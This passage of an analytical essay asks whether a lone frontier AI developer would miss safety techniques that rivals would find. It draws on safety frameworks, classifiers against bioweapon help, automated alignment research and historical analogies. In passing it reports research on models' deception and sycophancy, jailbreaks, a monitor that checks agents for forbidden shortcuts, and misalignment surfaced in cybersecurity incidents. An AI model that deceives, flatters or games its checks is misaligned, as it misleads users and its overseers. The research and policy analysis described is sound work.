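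Their reasons probably differ. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of Mistral, a French company, consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss the most severe risks. Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed as Zhipu, largely defers to government regulation. Other signatories may see little need for a framework because their models are too weak to reach anyone's thresholds.

Later adoptions will be even harder to interpret because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies can use one to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Evaluators who want to measure voluntary adoption should end the timeline when the law begins to apply to a company, and record any company that had not published by then as not yet having adopted one.

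### What the followers adopted

GovAI reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This shows that they could absorb the idea, but not that they would have had it themselves, because they had already seen it. In the earlier model, copying is evidence of how readily a developer takes up other people's findings, not of its own discovery rate. About half of the 21 possible followers have adopted a framework, but the share would probably have been lower without the government deadline they had to meet.

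Followers can also adopt the form of a practice without much of its content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

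The gap between the combined score and the median was largest for governance, such as risk committees and internal audits, where the combined score was 75% and the median 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have used these methods for decades, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies know about them but have not adopted them. For analysing risk, such as deciding how much of it is acceptable, even the combined score was only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for frontier AI may not exist yet.

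A single developer could read about risk committees as easily as competing developers could, so it would have little need of rivals to come up with the idea, although competition might have provided a reason to adopt it. Methods for risk analysis may still need to be invented, so a developer without rivals could miss ideas that they would have had.

Some of the best practices came from companies well behind the frontier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42, for example, was the only company assessed that had a dedicated management committee for AI risk. But Stelling and colleagues point out that promises are easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger them, so a framework from such a company is weaker evidence that the practice would work at a frontier developer.

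### When companies retreat

A timeline of first adoptions does not show whether a developer later dropped part of what it adopted, as Anthropic did. The 2023 version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge after 29 months. Anthropic still counts as an adopter under the broad definition, which requires only a frontier safety policy, but since that date it has not met a definition that requires a pledge to pause.

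Even the date of Anthropic's retreat from its pledge is debatable. GovAI notes that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and that the second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Someone who thinks the wider exception had already made the pledge meaningless would date the retreat sixteen months earlier. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

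Other developers have retreated too. Stelling and colleagues found that in August 2025 xAI replaced a firm promise of outside testing of its safeguards with weaker wording. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, also from 2025, lets the company justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The Future of Life Institute judges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Google DeepMind's change came before Anthropic's rewrite, so it cannot have been copied from it. All of these companies faced the same competitive pressure, which could have produced similar retreats without any copying.

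The Seoul signatories had promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They had also promised to explain any change of approach publicly. Anthropic explained its change at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A good timeline should therefore record when a practice ended as well as when it started, with the stated reason for each.

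Anthropic's reason for weakening its policy was a worry it shares with ARC Evals, that careless developers would set the pace if cautious ones paused. In the same rewrite, it promised that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would delay its own until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If Anthropic were the only developer, this condition would hold permanently once it had such a model. Rivalry therefore helped to spread the policies and later gave Anthropic, the first to adopt one, a reason to weaken its own. The new promise is untested, however, and Anthropic could revise it as it revised the old one.

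### Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

Technical safeguards can spread much faster than policies. A classifier in this sense is a separate model that checks what users ask and what the main model writes, and blocks dangerous material such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced safeguards of this kind in 2025, but who was first depends on the evidence:

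| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public description of the method | January 2025, in a paper on "constitutional classifiers" | April 2025, with the models o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI 11 weeks later |
| Announced use on a flagship model | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | April 2025, with o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic 5 weeks later |
| Use as part of the safeguards its own framework requires | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | OpenAI 8 weeks later |

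Either company may also have run weaker filters earlier without announcing them. The lags are so short that a list mixing the three kinds of evidence could show either company first, depending on which one its compiler expected to lead.

Eleven weeks is probably too short for OpenAI to have copied the whole safeguard from Anthropic's paper, so it most likely started before it could read the paper. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, describes the work such a safeguard requires besides research. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers block, decide who deserves an exemption, and make sure that partners who sell the model use the same protections. The basic idea was not new to either company, since companies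 had long used classifiers to filter harmful text.

But if the two companies worked separately, their finishing so close together suggests that something raised the discovery rate for both. At a rate of 10% a year, a company has only about a 2% chance of arriving at a technique in any given 11 weeks. The likely cause is that their models were becoming dangerous in the same way at the same time. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before safeguards, was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both companies' frameworks also required stronger safeguards at about that point.

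A trigger of this kind supports those who doubt that rivalry matters, because a single developer would also meet it once its models were good enough. But the frameworks were part of the trigger, and they had spread from one company to another. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of pressure from the company's policy. He believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. He has a stake in the policy, though he also says he is unsure whether the effort was worthwhile.

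If OpenAI adopted its framework partly because Anthropic had, Anthropic may also have contributed to OpenAI's quick work on classifiers, even if nobody at OpenAI copied them. The result with OpenAI as the only remaining developer therefore depends on when its rivals vanish. If they vanish at the end of 2024, OpenAI keeps its framework and very probably builds the classifiers, but if the rivals vanish in 2022, it may have no framework that requires them.

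The dates also depend on how cautious each company was. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic activated the stronger protections when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A less cautious company with the same model could reasonably have waited, and its lag would have been longer even though it knew just as much.

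### Telling copying, parallel work and refusal apart

A short lag is evidence of parallel work only if it is shorter than the time a competent follower would need to copy. That time varies widely between practices. A company could write a basic safety policy in a few weeks if its managers agreed, so OpenAI's three-month lag was more than enough time to copy one. Three months would be little time to copy a safeguard that many departments have to build and run.

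A common source can also produce a short lag. Karnofsky says that he and METR pitched the idea of scaling policies in 2023. Two companies that heard the same pitch could publish within months of each other without either copying the other. If there had been only one developer, it could have heard the pitch too.

The plausible causes of a long lag depend on the practice. A company can use a training method for years without telling anyone, so a long lag for a training method may only reflect secrecy. Later papers, model documentation and former employees sometimes reveal the earlier use. Secrecy cannot explain a long lag for a published safety policy, because publishing it is part of the practice.

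Low demand is the more likely explanation for a lag when the company's models were not yet capable enough for the safeguard to be useful. It may help to measure each company's lag from when its own models became that capable, rather than from the first adoption by any company. A company that adopts a safeguard two years after its rival, but within a month of building a comparable model, has not been slow in a way that matters for safety.

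A company that needed a safety innovation and knew about it but did not adopt it probably rejected the idea, and it may have publicly explained why. This is the most worrying kind of lag for the single-developer case. Among the companies without a safety framework, Mistral is the clearest example, since it signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework.

Short lags may become less informative. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own, provided it can do so at similar or lower cost. If it now adopts a rival's technique within weeks, it may just be keeping that promise.

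## Estimating what one developer would have found by itself

Adoption lags provide little information about d, the surviving developer's own discovery rate. In most of the invented examples, d was 0.10 whether or not the developer had rivals, but a real developer's d has to be estimated.

### Several attempts at one problem

The economist Richard Nelson studied how many competing projects a sponsor should pay for when nobody knows which will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that the US Air Force had most to gain from parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Many safety techniques fit these conditions, since trying a training method on a small model costs little compared with training a frontier model.

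If n teams each have a chance p of solving a problem, and their successes are independent, then:

chance that at least one team succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 20%, the chance that at least one team finds the innovation is 20% with one team, 36% with two, 49% with three and 59% with four. Each new team raises the chance by less than the one before.

The formula is wrong if the teams make the same mistakes. Suppose all four teams rely on the assumption that people can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they all fail if it is false. Let q be the chance that the assumption is true. If each team's overall chance of success is still p = 20%, its chance when the assumption is true is p/q. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then q × (1 − (1 − p/q)^n).

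| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each team's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 59% |
| 80% | 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the teams always succeed or fail together, so four are no better than one. Hiring more teams can't fully solve this problem. If their shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true, eight teams have a 49% chance of success, and no number of teams can do better than 50%. Four teams whose shared assumption has an 80% chance of being true do better than that.

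In the earlier example, the lone developer's rate had to rise from 0.10 to 0.40 to make up for losing its rivals. If the 0.10 came from one team, four independent teams would be enough. But if all four teams relied on the same assumption, and it had a 50% chance of being true, their combined rate would be only about 0.27 over the first two years.

### Teams inside one company

Nelson's sponsor was a single customer, so his argument does not require rival companies. A lone developer could also fund several teams and, unlike a group of rivals, could compare their early results, stop the weakest projects and move their staff to better ones. Rivals that keep their failures secret may all waste months on the same failed approach.

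However, the teams would have the same managers, hiring standards and computing budget, and would probably experiment on the same models. Managers also tend to close the less promising project when money is short, even if it is the only one that doesn't depend on a doubtful assumption. A researcher whose managers reject an idea can take it to a competitor only if one exists.

Separate companies aren't fully independent either. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin point out that many scientific problems, and many of the possible ways of attacking them, are public knowledge. This is less true of applied research, where companies keep more to themselves. But AI companies read the same papers and hire from each other, and both companies that trained chatbots on written rules had started from RLHF.

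If four companies belong in the 80% row of the table and four teams inside one company belong in the 50% row, rivalry raises the chance of success by 11 percentage points. These placements are guesses, but the company's history can improve them. Evaluators can check whether the company has ever funded two approaches to the same problem, and how long the less popular one survived. Anthropic did something like this when it tried to train models without superposition while also exploring sparse autoencoders.

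### Evidence from software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured how the number of competitors affects the solutions they find. They used 9,661 contests that the company TopCoder ran on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. Entrants had 75 minutes to write programs to solve three problems, and an automatic system scored the programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, gave many rooms the same problems, and ranked people mainly within their own room.

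The rooms differed in size largely by accident, because entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some who signed up never appeared. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms given the same problem, after adjusting for the entrants' skill.

Each extra entrant lowered the room's average score by about 5 points, compared with a typical average of 283. Scores fell throughout the range, which the researchers attribute to people trying less when they are less likely to win. But the best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A larger room has more people who might produce an exceptional solution, even though each has less reason to try.

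The balance between these effects depended on the type of problem. About half of the problems came from a single field and usually had a standard solution. In one of these, entrants had to work out how many playing cards they needed to stack to reach a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields. One problem about basketball involved geometry and graph theory, and 338 people opened it but only 47 submitted a program that passed the tests.

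| Type of problem | Effect of one more entrant on average score | Effect on best score |
|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The +2.2 is the sum of two imprecise estimates, so the true gain could be zero. There is stronger evidence that extra entrants did less harm on the harder-to-predict problems.

Safety research seems closer to the second type, because researchers often don't know which approach will work. If so, the contests give defenders of rivalry some support. However, 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study doesn't show what happens when four developers become one. In the usual economic theory, a single contestant makes little effort because there is nobody to beat, and effort rises with the first few competitors before it falls. Korpeoglu (2015) adds that more entrants raise the expected performance of the runner-up, so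 winning takes more effort. On this theory, open contests are the best choice more often than earlier work claimed.

The contests also differ from safety research in ways that don't clearly favour either side. TopCoder could check each program automatically, whereas researchers may wait years to learn whether a safety technique works on more capable models. Contestants could change only how hard they thought for 75 minutes, while a company can also hire people or buy computers. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, though, and the effect on average scores was similar in the rest. So competition for reputation alone seems able to change how hard people work, and reputation is one reason companies publish safety research.

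### Incentives with and without rivals

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) note that economists have found similar opposing effects in ordinary markets. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an innovation than a company that faces competition, because the new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a company makes 10 from its current product and would make 14 from a better one. The improvement is worth 4 to that company, but 14 to a newcomer that could use it to take over the market.

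In a 2005 study of British companies, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They explained that companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, while a company that has fallen behind expects little profit from catching up when competition is fierce. A market with three or four leading AI developers could be on either side of that point.

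Arrow's argument applies most directly to safety that customers will pay for, such as a chatbot that doesn't insult them. Much safety work instead prevents accidents, and the incentive to do it depends on who bears the cost of an accident. Suppose an accident at one company would cost the industry 100 in lost sales and new restrictions, spread evenly over four companies. A technique that cuts the chance of that accident from 10% to 5% is worth 5 to the industry but only 1.25 to the company that develops it. A lone developer would gain the full 5. But if customers responded to an accident by moving to the company's competitors, a company with rivals would have more to lose than a lone developer, whose customers would have nowhere else to go.

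A developer without rivals would also avoid the race to the bottom, so it could take longer over each model. In the earlier example, the lone developer and the outsiders had a combined rate of 0.30, half the rate in the world with rivals. If dangerous models took four years to arrive instead of two, the lone developer's world would have the same 70% chance of finding the technique in time. The developer could also save the cost of training several similar models and spend that money on safety. But nothing forces it to, and its managers might prefer higher profits or more capable models.

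Evaluators should therefore estimate separately how quickly the developer would find techniques and how much time it would have to look for them. Its record from before it faced strong competition may help with these estimates, although the developer was probably also smaller and poorer then.

### What each company worked on

A developer's past publications give some idea of which techniques it would have looked for. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

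| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways of training on human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons internally) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
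| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 |

The first four approaches account for 86% of the papers. The three companies competed throughout this period, yet they did little work in most of the same areas, which suggests that their research was far from independent. Delaney and colleagues expect model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design to stay neglected without outside support, because companies have little incentive to work on them.

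The companies' research differed, however. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 interpretability papers to Anthropic, out of a total they give as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this more than commercial incentives do. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interacting AI systems. Some of the team's work was relevant to safety, but none of it met the criteria for the count.

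We can use these differences to estimate d for a particular technique. In the earlier example, the combined discovery rate was 0.40 for the developer and its rivals and 0.20 for outsiders. Suppose the technique is in interpretability, and we split the 0.40 among the three companies in proportion to their papers, using the total of 19. Anthropic's rate is then about 0.25. With all three companies present, the chance that the technique is still missing after two years is 30%. If Anthropic is the only one of the three left, the chance is 40%. If only one of the other two is left, with half of the remaining rate, it is 58%. Papers are a crude measure of discovery, but using them is better than giving every company the same rate.

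Delaney and colleagues also list three commercial reasons for safety research: reputation, regulation and making models more useful. The last two would mostly still apply to a developer without rivals, but part of the reputational benefit would disappear. For example, impressive interpretability research helps a company recruit, but a lone developer has less need to impress researchers who can't go to a competitor.

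The counts leave out unpublished work, which is probably common in robustness, since publishing a defence can help attackers. They also assign each paper to only one approach. Strauss and colleagues later counted papers up to March 2025 but sorted them differently, so comparing their count with the earlier ones can't show how these areas have changed. Some have clearly grown. For example, by early 2026 Anthropic had internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, which is a form of control.

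### Research by AI agents

A lone developer may soon be able to raise its discovery rate without hiring anyone. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The copies of Claude closed 97% of it after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

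In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the others. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on several safety tests at once. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and an AI monitor checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts.

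On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

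Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between humans and agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The human group may not represent the strongest researchers. The test for damage to general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points in the models' scores for following instructions. Those scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

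The study is still good evidence that a single company can now test many more ideas on problems of this kind. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. If automation tripled every group's discovery rate in the earlier example, the chance that the technique was still missing after two years would fall from 55% to 17% without rivals, and from 30% to 3% with them. Having rivals would then lower that chance by 14 percentage points instead of 25.

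But this calculation assumes that the agents search in enough different directions, and there is evidence that they don't. Across all sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. On power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas to start from. They measured variety on a scale from 0 bits, when recent methods all belong to one family, to 3 bits, when they are spread evenly over eight families. The team with five ideas started with more variety than teams that shared one idea, 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, variety was near 0.4 bits, about what you get when 92% of methods come from one family and 8% from another.

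The loss of variety did not lower the agents' scores, and teams that started from human ideas did no better than teams that chose their own. But in Anthropic's April experiment, different starting points helped a lot. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. This may be because the August problems already had a large literature containing a good approach, so the agents lost little by converging on it. Convergence would do much more harm where the dominant approach is wrong, as in the rows of the first table where the shared assumption is likely to be false.

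A company can force its agents to try more varied methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated surprising, the winning methods became more novel, and their scores matched or beat those of the unrestricted runs. In separate simulated conversations, however, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Rival companies would also add some variety, since their agents would be built on different models, whose blind spots may differ. No experiment here compares such a mixture with agents from a single company.

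Agents also need a measurable goal. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because the agents have nothing to improve when no test exists. Anthropic found this kind of gap in 2026, when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment, and it has since added tests for the behaviour.

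Automated research should not raise the estimate of d for techniques invented before about 2025, because AI agents could not yet do this work. It matters more to someone deciding whether to merge today's companies, who should count the agents' work as additional attempts but not as independent ones.

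## Evidence from monopolies, state programmes and isolated research communities

No organisation has ever done all the frontier AI work alone, so evidence about what a lone developer would miss has to come from other fields. The closest comparisons are scientists whom war or politics cut off from each other, the American telephone monopoly, and the state programmes that built nuclear weapons and reactors.

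### Science divided by the First World War

When war began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, mainly Britain, France and later the United States, lost most of their contact with colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to study how research changes when one group can no longer follow another's work.

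Arrival stamps on journals at Harvard's library show how badly the First World War disrupted scientific communication. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. For the British journal *Nature*, the delay rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

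Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in about 35,000 papers from leading journals, counting only references to work from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of references to work from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share to work from the authors' own country, a drop of about 85% from its pre-war level. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so it is more likely that they had not seen the newer work than that they refused to cite it.

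The two camps' research topics also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues used a program that rates two titles as similar if their words tend to appear in the same contexts. After 1914, papers' similarity to those of the opposing camp fell by about half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to papers from their own country. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change, and leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, made little difference.

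If capable scientists tended toward the same discoveries regardless of what they read, the two camps' research should have stayed more similar. But titles show a paper's topic rather than its findings, and Iaria and colleagues did not count how many results both camps found. So the study is good evidence that isolated groups choose different problems, but only indirect evidence that they miss each other's discoveries.

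Iaria and colleagues also measured scientific output. Before the war, about a third of American biochemists' references to the very best research were to work from what became the enemy camp, mostly Germany. After 1914 their output of papers fell about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who depended more on work done at home. Scientists who depended on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The war disrupted research in many other ways, but the results held up when the researchers allowed for differences between camps and fields in each year. They also checked 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.

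The earlier model left this effect out because it kept the developer's discovery rate the same when its rivals vanished. If losing the rivals' papers cut that rate by 30%, from 0.10 to 0.07, the chance that the technique is still missing after two years would rise only from 55% to 58%. If the outsiders' discovery rate also fell by 30%, the chance would rise to 66%. The drop in papers is a rough measure of the drop in discoveries, and AI companies publish only some of what they learn, so the true loss could well be smaller.

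When isolated research communities drift toward different topics, together they may cover a wider range of problems than two communities that read the same journals. AI companies probably gain less of this variety because they share papers and staff.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War produced a longer separation. Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' foreign mail and required special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, and afterwards Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran describe how differently the two communities developed.

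American mathematicians published about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians in the 1980s. Yet there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in the theory of integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute most of the difference to which mathematicians happened to start schools of research in each country. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov trained a generation of mathematicians, including Vladimir Arnold, who founded a new branch of geometry. Americans did far less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. In the 1950s, John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard started similar schools in the study of manifolds, which are spaces that look flat close up, and Soviet mathematicians never replicated their work.

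Lawrence Shepp, a Bell Labs mathematician who knew some of his Soviet counterparts, thought politics also kept them away from statistics, since it meant handling sensitive data, which was dangerous. If there were only one AI developer, its researchers could likewise have nowhere else to pursue work that its managers disliked.

Some of the most important results did appear on both sides. One is NP-completeness, a property of certain problems, such as many scheduling puzzles, whose answers are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Stephen Cook published the idea in 1971 and Richard Karp extended it. Cook (1998) confirmed in *Cook vs Karp on NP completeness*, a message to a mathematicians' mailing list, that Leonid Levin had reached similar ideas in the Soviet Union independently of them both. *A Brief History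 of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) credits Cook and Levin equally.

The Soviet computer scientist Boris Trakhtenbrot recalls that problems requiring a search through every possibility had been an active area of Soviet research for decades when Levin worked on them. Both communities considered the subject important before either had the result, so we would expect duplicate discoveries.

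Other results were found in only one research community. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could help. The Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin could help, because his colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

Even published results did not always reach other research communities. Soviet rockets detected a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet papers appeared in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced the same belt as a new discovery. The Americans had found it without relying on the Soviet work, but only because nobody had read the translations. A single developer might overlook outsiders' papers in the same way.

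These examples don't show what share of important results had a counterpart. Clancy points out that, taken literally, the usual rates of simultaneous discovery imply that two fully isolated communities would miss most of each other's work. Suppose that results appeared evenly from 1945 to 1990, and that the other side had a 3% chance per year of finding each one. About 54% would still have no counterpart in 1990. If the chance was 10% a year, as it might be for important problems, about 21% would have none. Clancy suggests counting how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart, but he leaves the answer open.

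The years after the Soviet collapse offer a weaker test. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose to 40% above their earlier trend, so Americans had overlooked older work that they found useful once they knew about it.

Total output did not grow after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States. Borjas and Doran used the pre-1992 publication record of established American mathematicians to predict that the group would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. That group and the Soviet émigrés together published about 9,250, a difference within the margin of error. Clancy wonders whether the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or whether both sides had found them. A more mundane explanation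 is that émigrés largely took posts that Americans would have filled, since American research departments had 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. When the number of jobs is fixed, we can't use the number of papers to judge how many of the newcomers' ideas were new.

### The Bell System

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries ran most of the American telephone network. They also made their own equipment and owned Bell Labs, whose record is the best evidence that a monopoly can invent. Bell Labs physicists built the first transistor in 1947. Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948 while working there, and Richard Hamming, also at Bell Labs, published his error-correcting codes in 1950.

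An earlier Bell invention, the control chart, is closer to a safety practice. Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s to help factories distinguish ordinary variation from real faults. Bell owned the equipment it made and had to repair it for decades, so it had good reason to want fewer faults. An AI developer that bore the full cost of its own accidents would have a similar reason to prevent them.

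In the early 1960s Paul Baran of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, proposed a communications network that would cut messages into small blocks and route each one separately, so that the network could survive the loss of many of its parts. Managers at AT&T, the monopolist, turned it down. Donald Davies, a scientist at a British government laboratory, reached the same idea independently in 1965. The delay ended because an American defence agency had the money to build a network of this kind, which it began running in 1969. Since two outsiders had found the technique and AT&T didn't want it, this case is evidence about whether a monopolist would use an innovation, not whether it would discover one.

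Economists have better data on what others could do with Bell's own inventions. The US government had sued Bell for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. Bell settled in 1956 by signing a consent decree that required it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents of other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

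A 2017 working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, also called *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated the increase at 17%, mostly from young and small companies. At that rate, 117 inventions appeared for every 100 there would otherwise have been, so about 15% of the total depended on the licences. Neither Bell nor anyone else would have developed those inventions, at least for a while, as long as Bell controlled the patents.

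The effect was probably missing in telecommunications because the decree left Bell in control of the telephone network and the subsidiary that supplied it, so a newcomer with a better switch had few customers. The equivalent for AI would be a law that made a single developer share its safety techniques. Outsiders could use them on small models and in other products, but would have little use for a method that only the operator of the frontier model can apply.

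Bell had a monopoly on telephones, but Bell Labs had rivals in many of the fields where it became famous, because universities and companies such as General Electric and RCA were working on electronics at the same time. Regulators also let Bell recover research costs from telephone customers, which gave it a steadier budget than most companies have. Bell's record therefore shows that an organisation with little competition for its customers can invent a great deal, but not that an organisation without any scientific rivals would do the same.

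### Two American weapons laboratories

After the Second World War a single laboratory, Los Alamos, designed America's nuclear weapons. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and in September 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore in California. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November, before Livermore had tested anything, and Livermore's first two tests in 1953 produced far smaller explosions than its designers had hoped. Los Alamos therefore built the device without Livermore's help, although the campaign for a second laboratory may have sped up its work.

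Livermore did better later. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a powerful warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile, while Los Alamos was more cautious. Livermore's design entered service in 1960. Supporters of competition would expect this, since one group took on a goal that the other thought too ambitious. But the government paid for both laboratories and set their tasks, so they were two teams in one programme. A single AI developer could also set up two teams.

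The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes formal Cold War contests in which Los Alamos and Livermore each proposed a design for the explosive part of a warhead. (The NNSA is the agency that now oversees the laboratories.) A separate branch of Sandia, a third laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts, supported each laboratory's team.

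Until 1992, the United States could test a nuclear weapon to find out whether its design worked. The official summary of the report calls such a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. After testing stopped, the laboratories had to rely much more on experts checking each other's work, both within each laboratory and between laboratories. A second laboratory is most useful as a checker when nobody can run the decisive experiment. AI companies cannot run that experiment for techniques meant for models more capable than any that exist.

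Tabirian (2016) reports in *Committee: Weapons Design Competitions Necessary to Maintain Expertise* that a committee found too little design competition to maintain the laboratories' design and production skills. This is a concern about losing practice, which is different from finding that one laboratory would have missed something.

Rivalry doesn't easily explain the weapons' safety features, because Sandia had two branches but no rival laboratory in this field. It did have accidents to learn from, including crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 that scattered plutonium. A bomb in a crashed aircraft should not produce a nuclear explosion, and its conventional explosive should preferably not go off either. In the 1970s Sandia's engineers developed a system in which one component blocks stray electricity from the detonators and another fails early in a fire, which disables the weapon.

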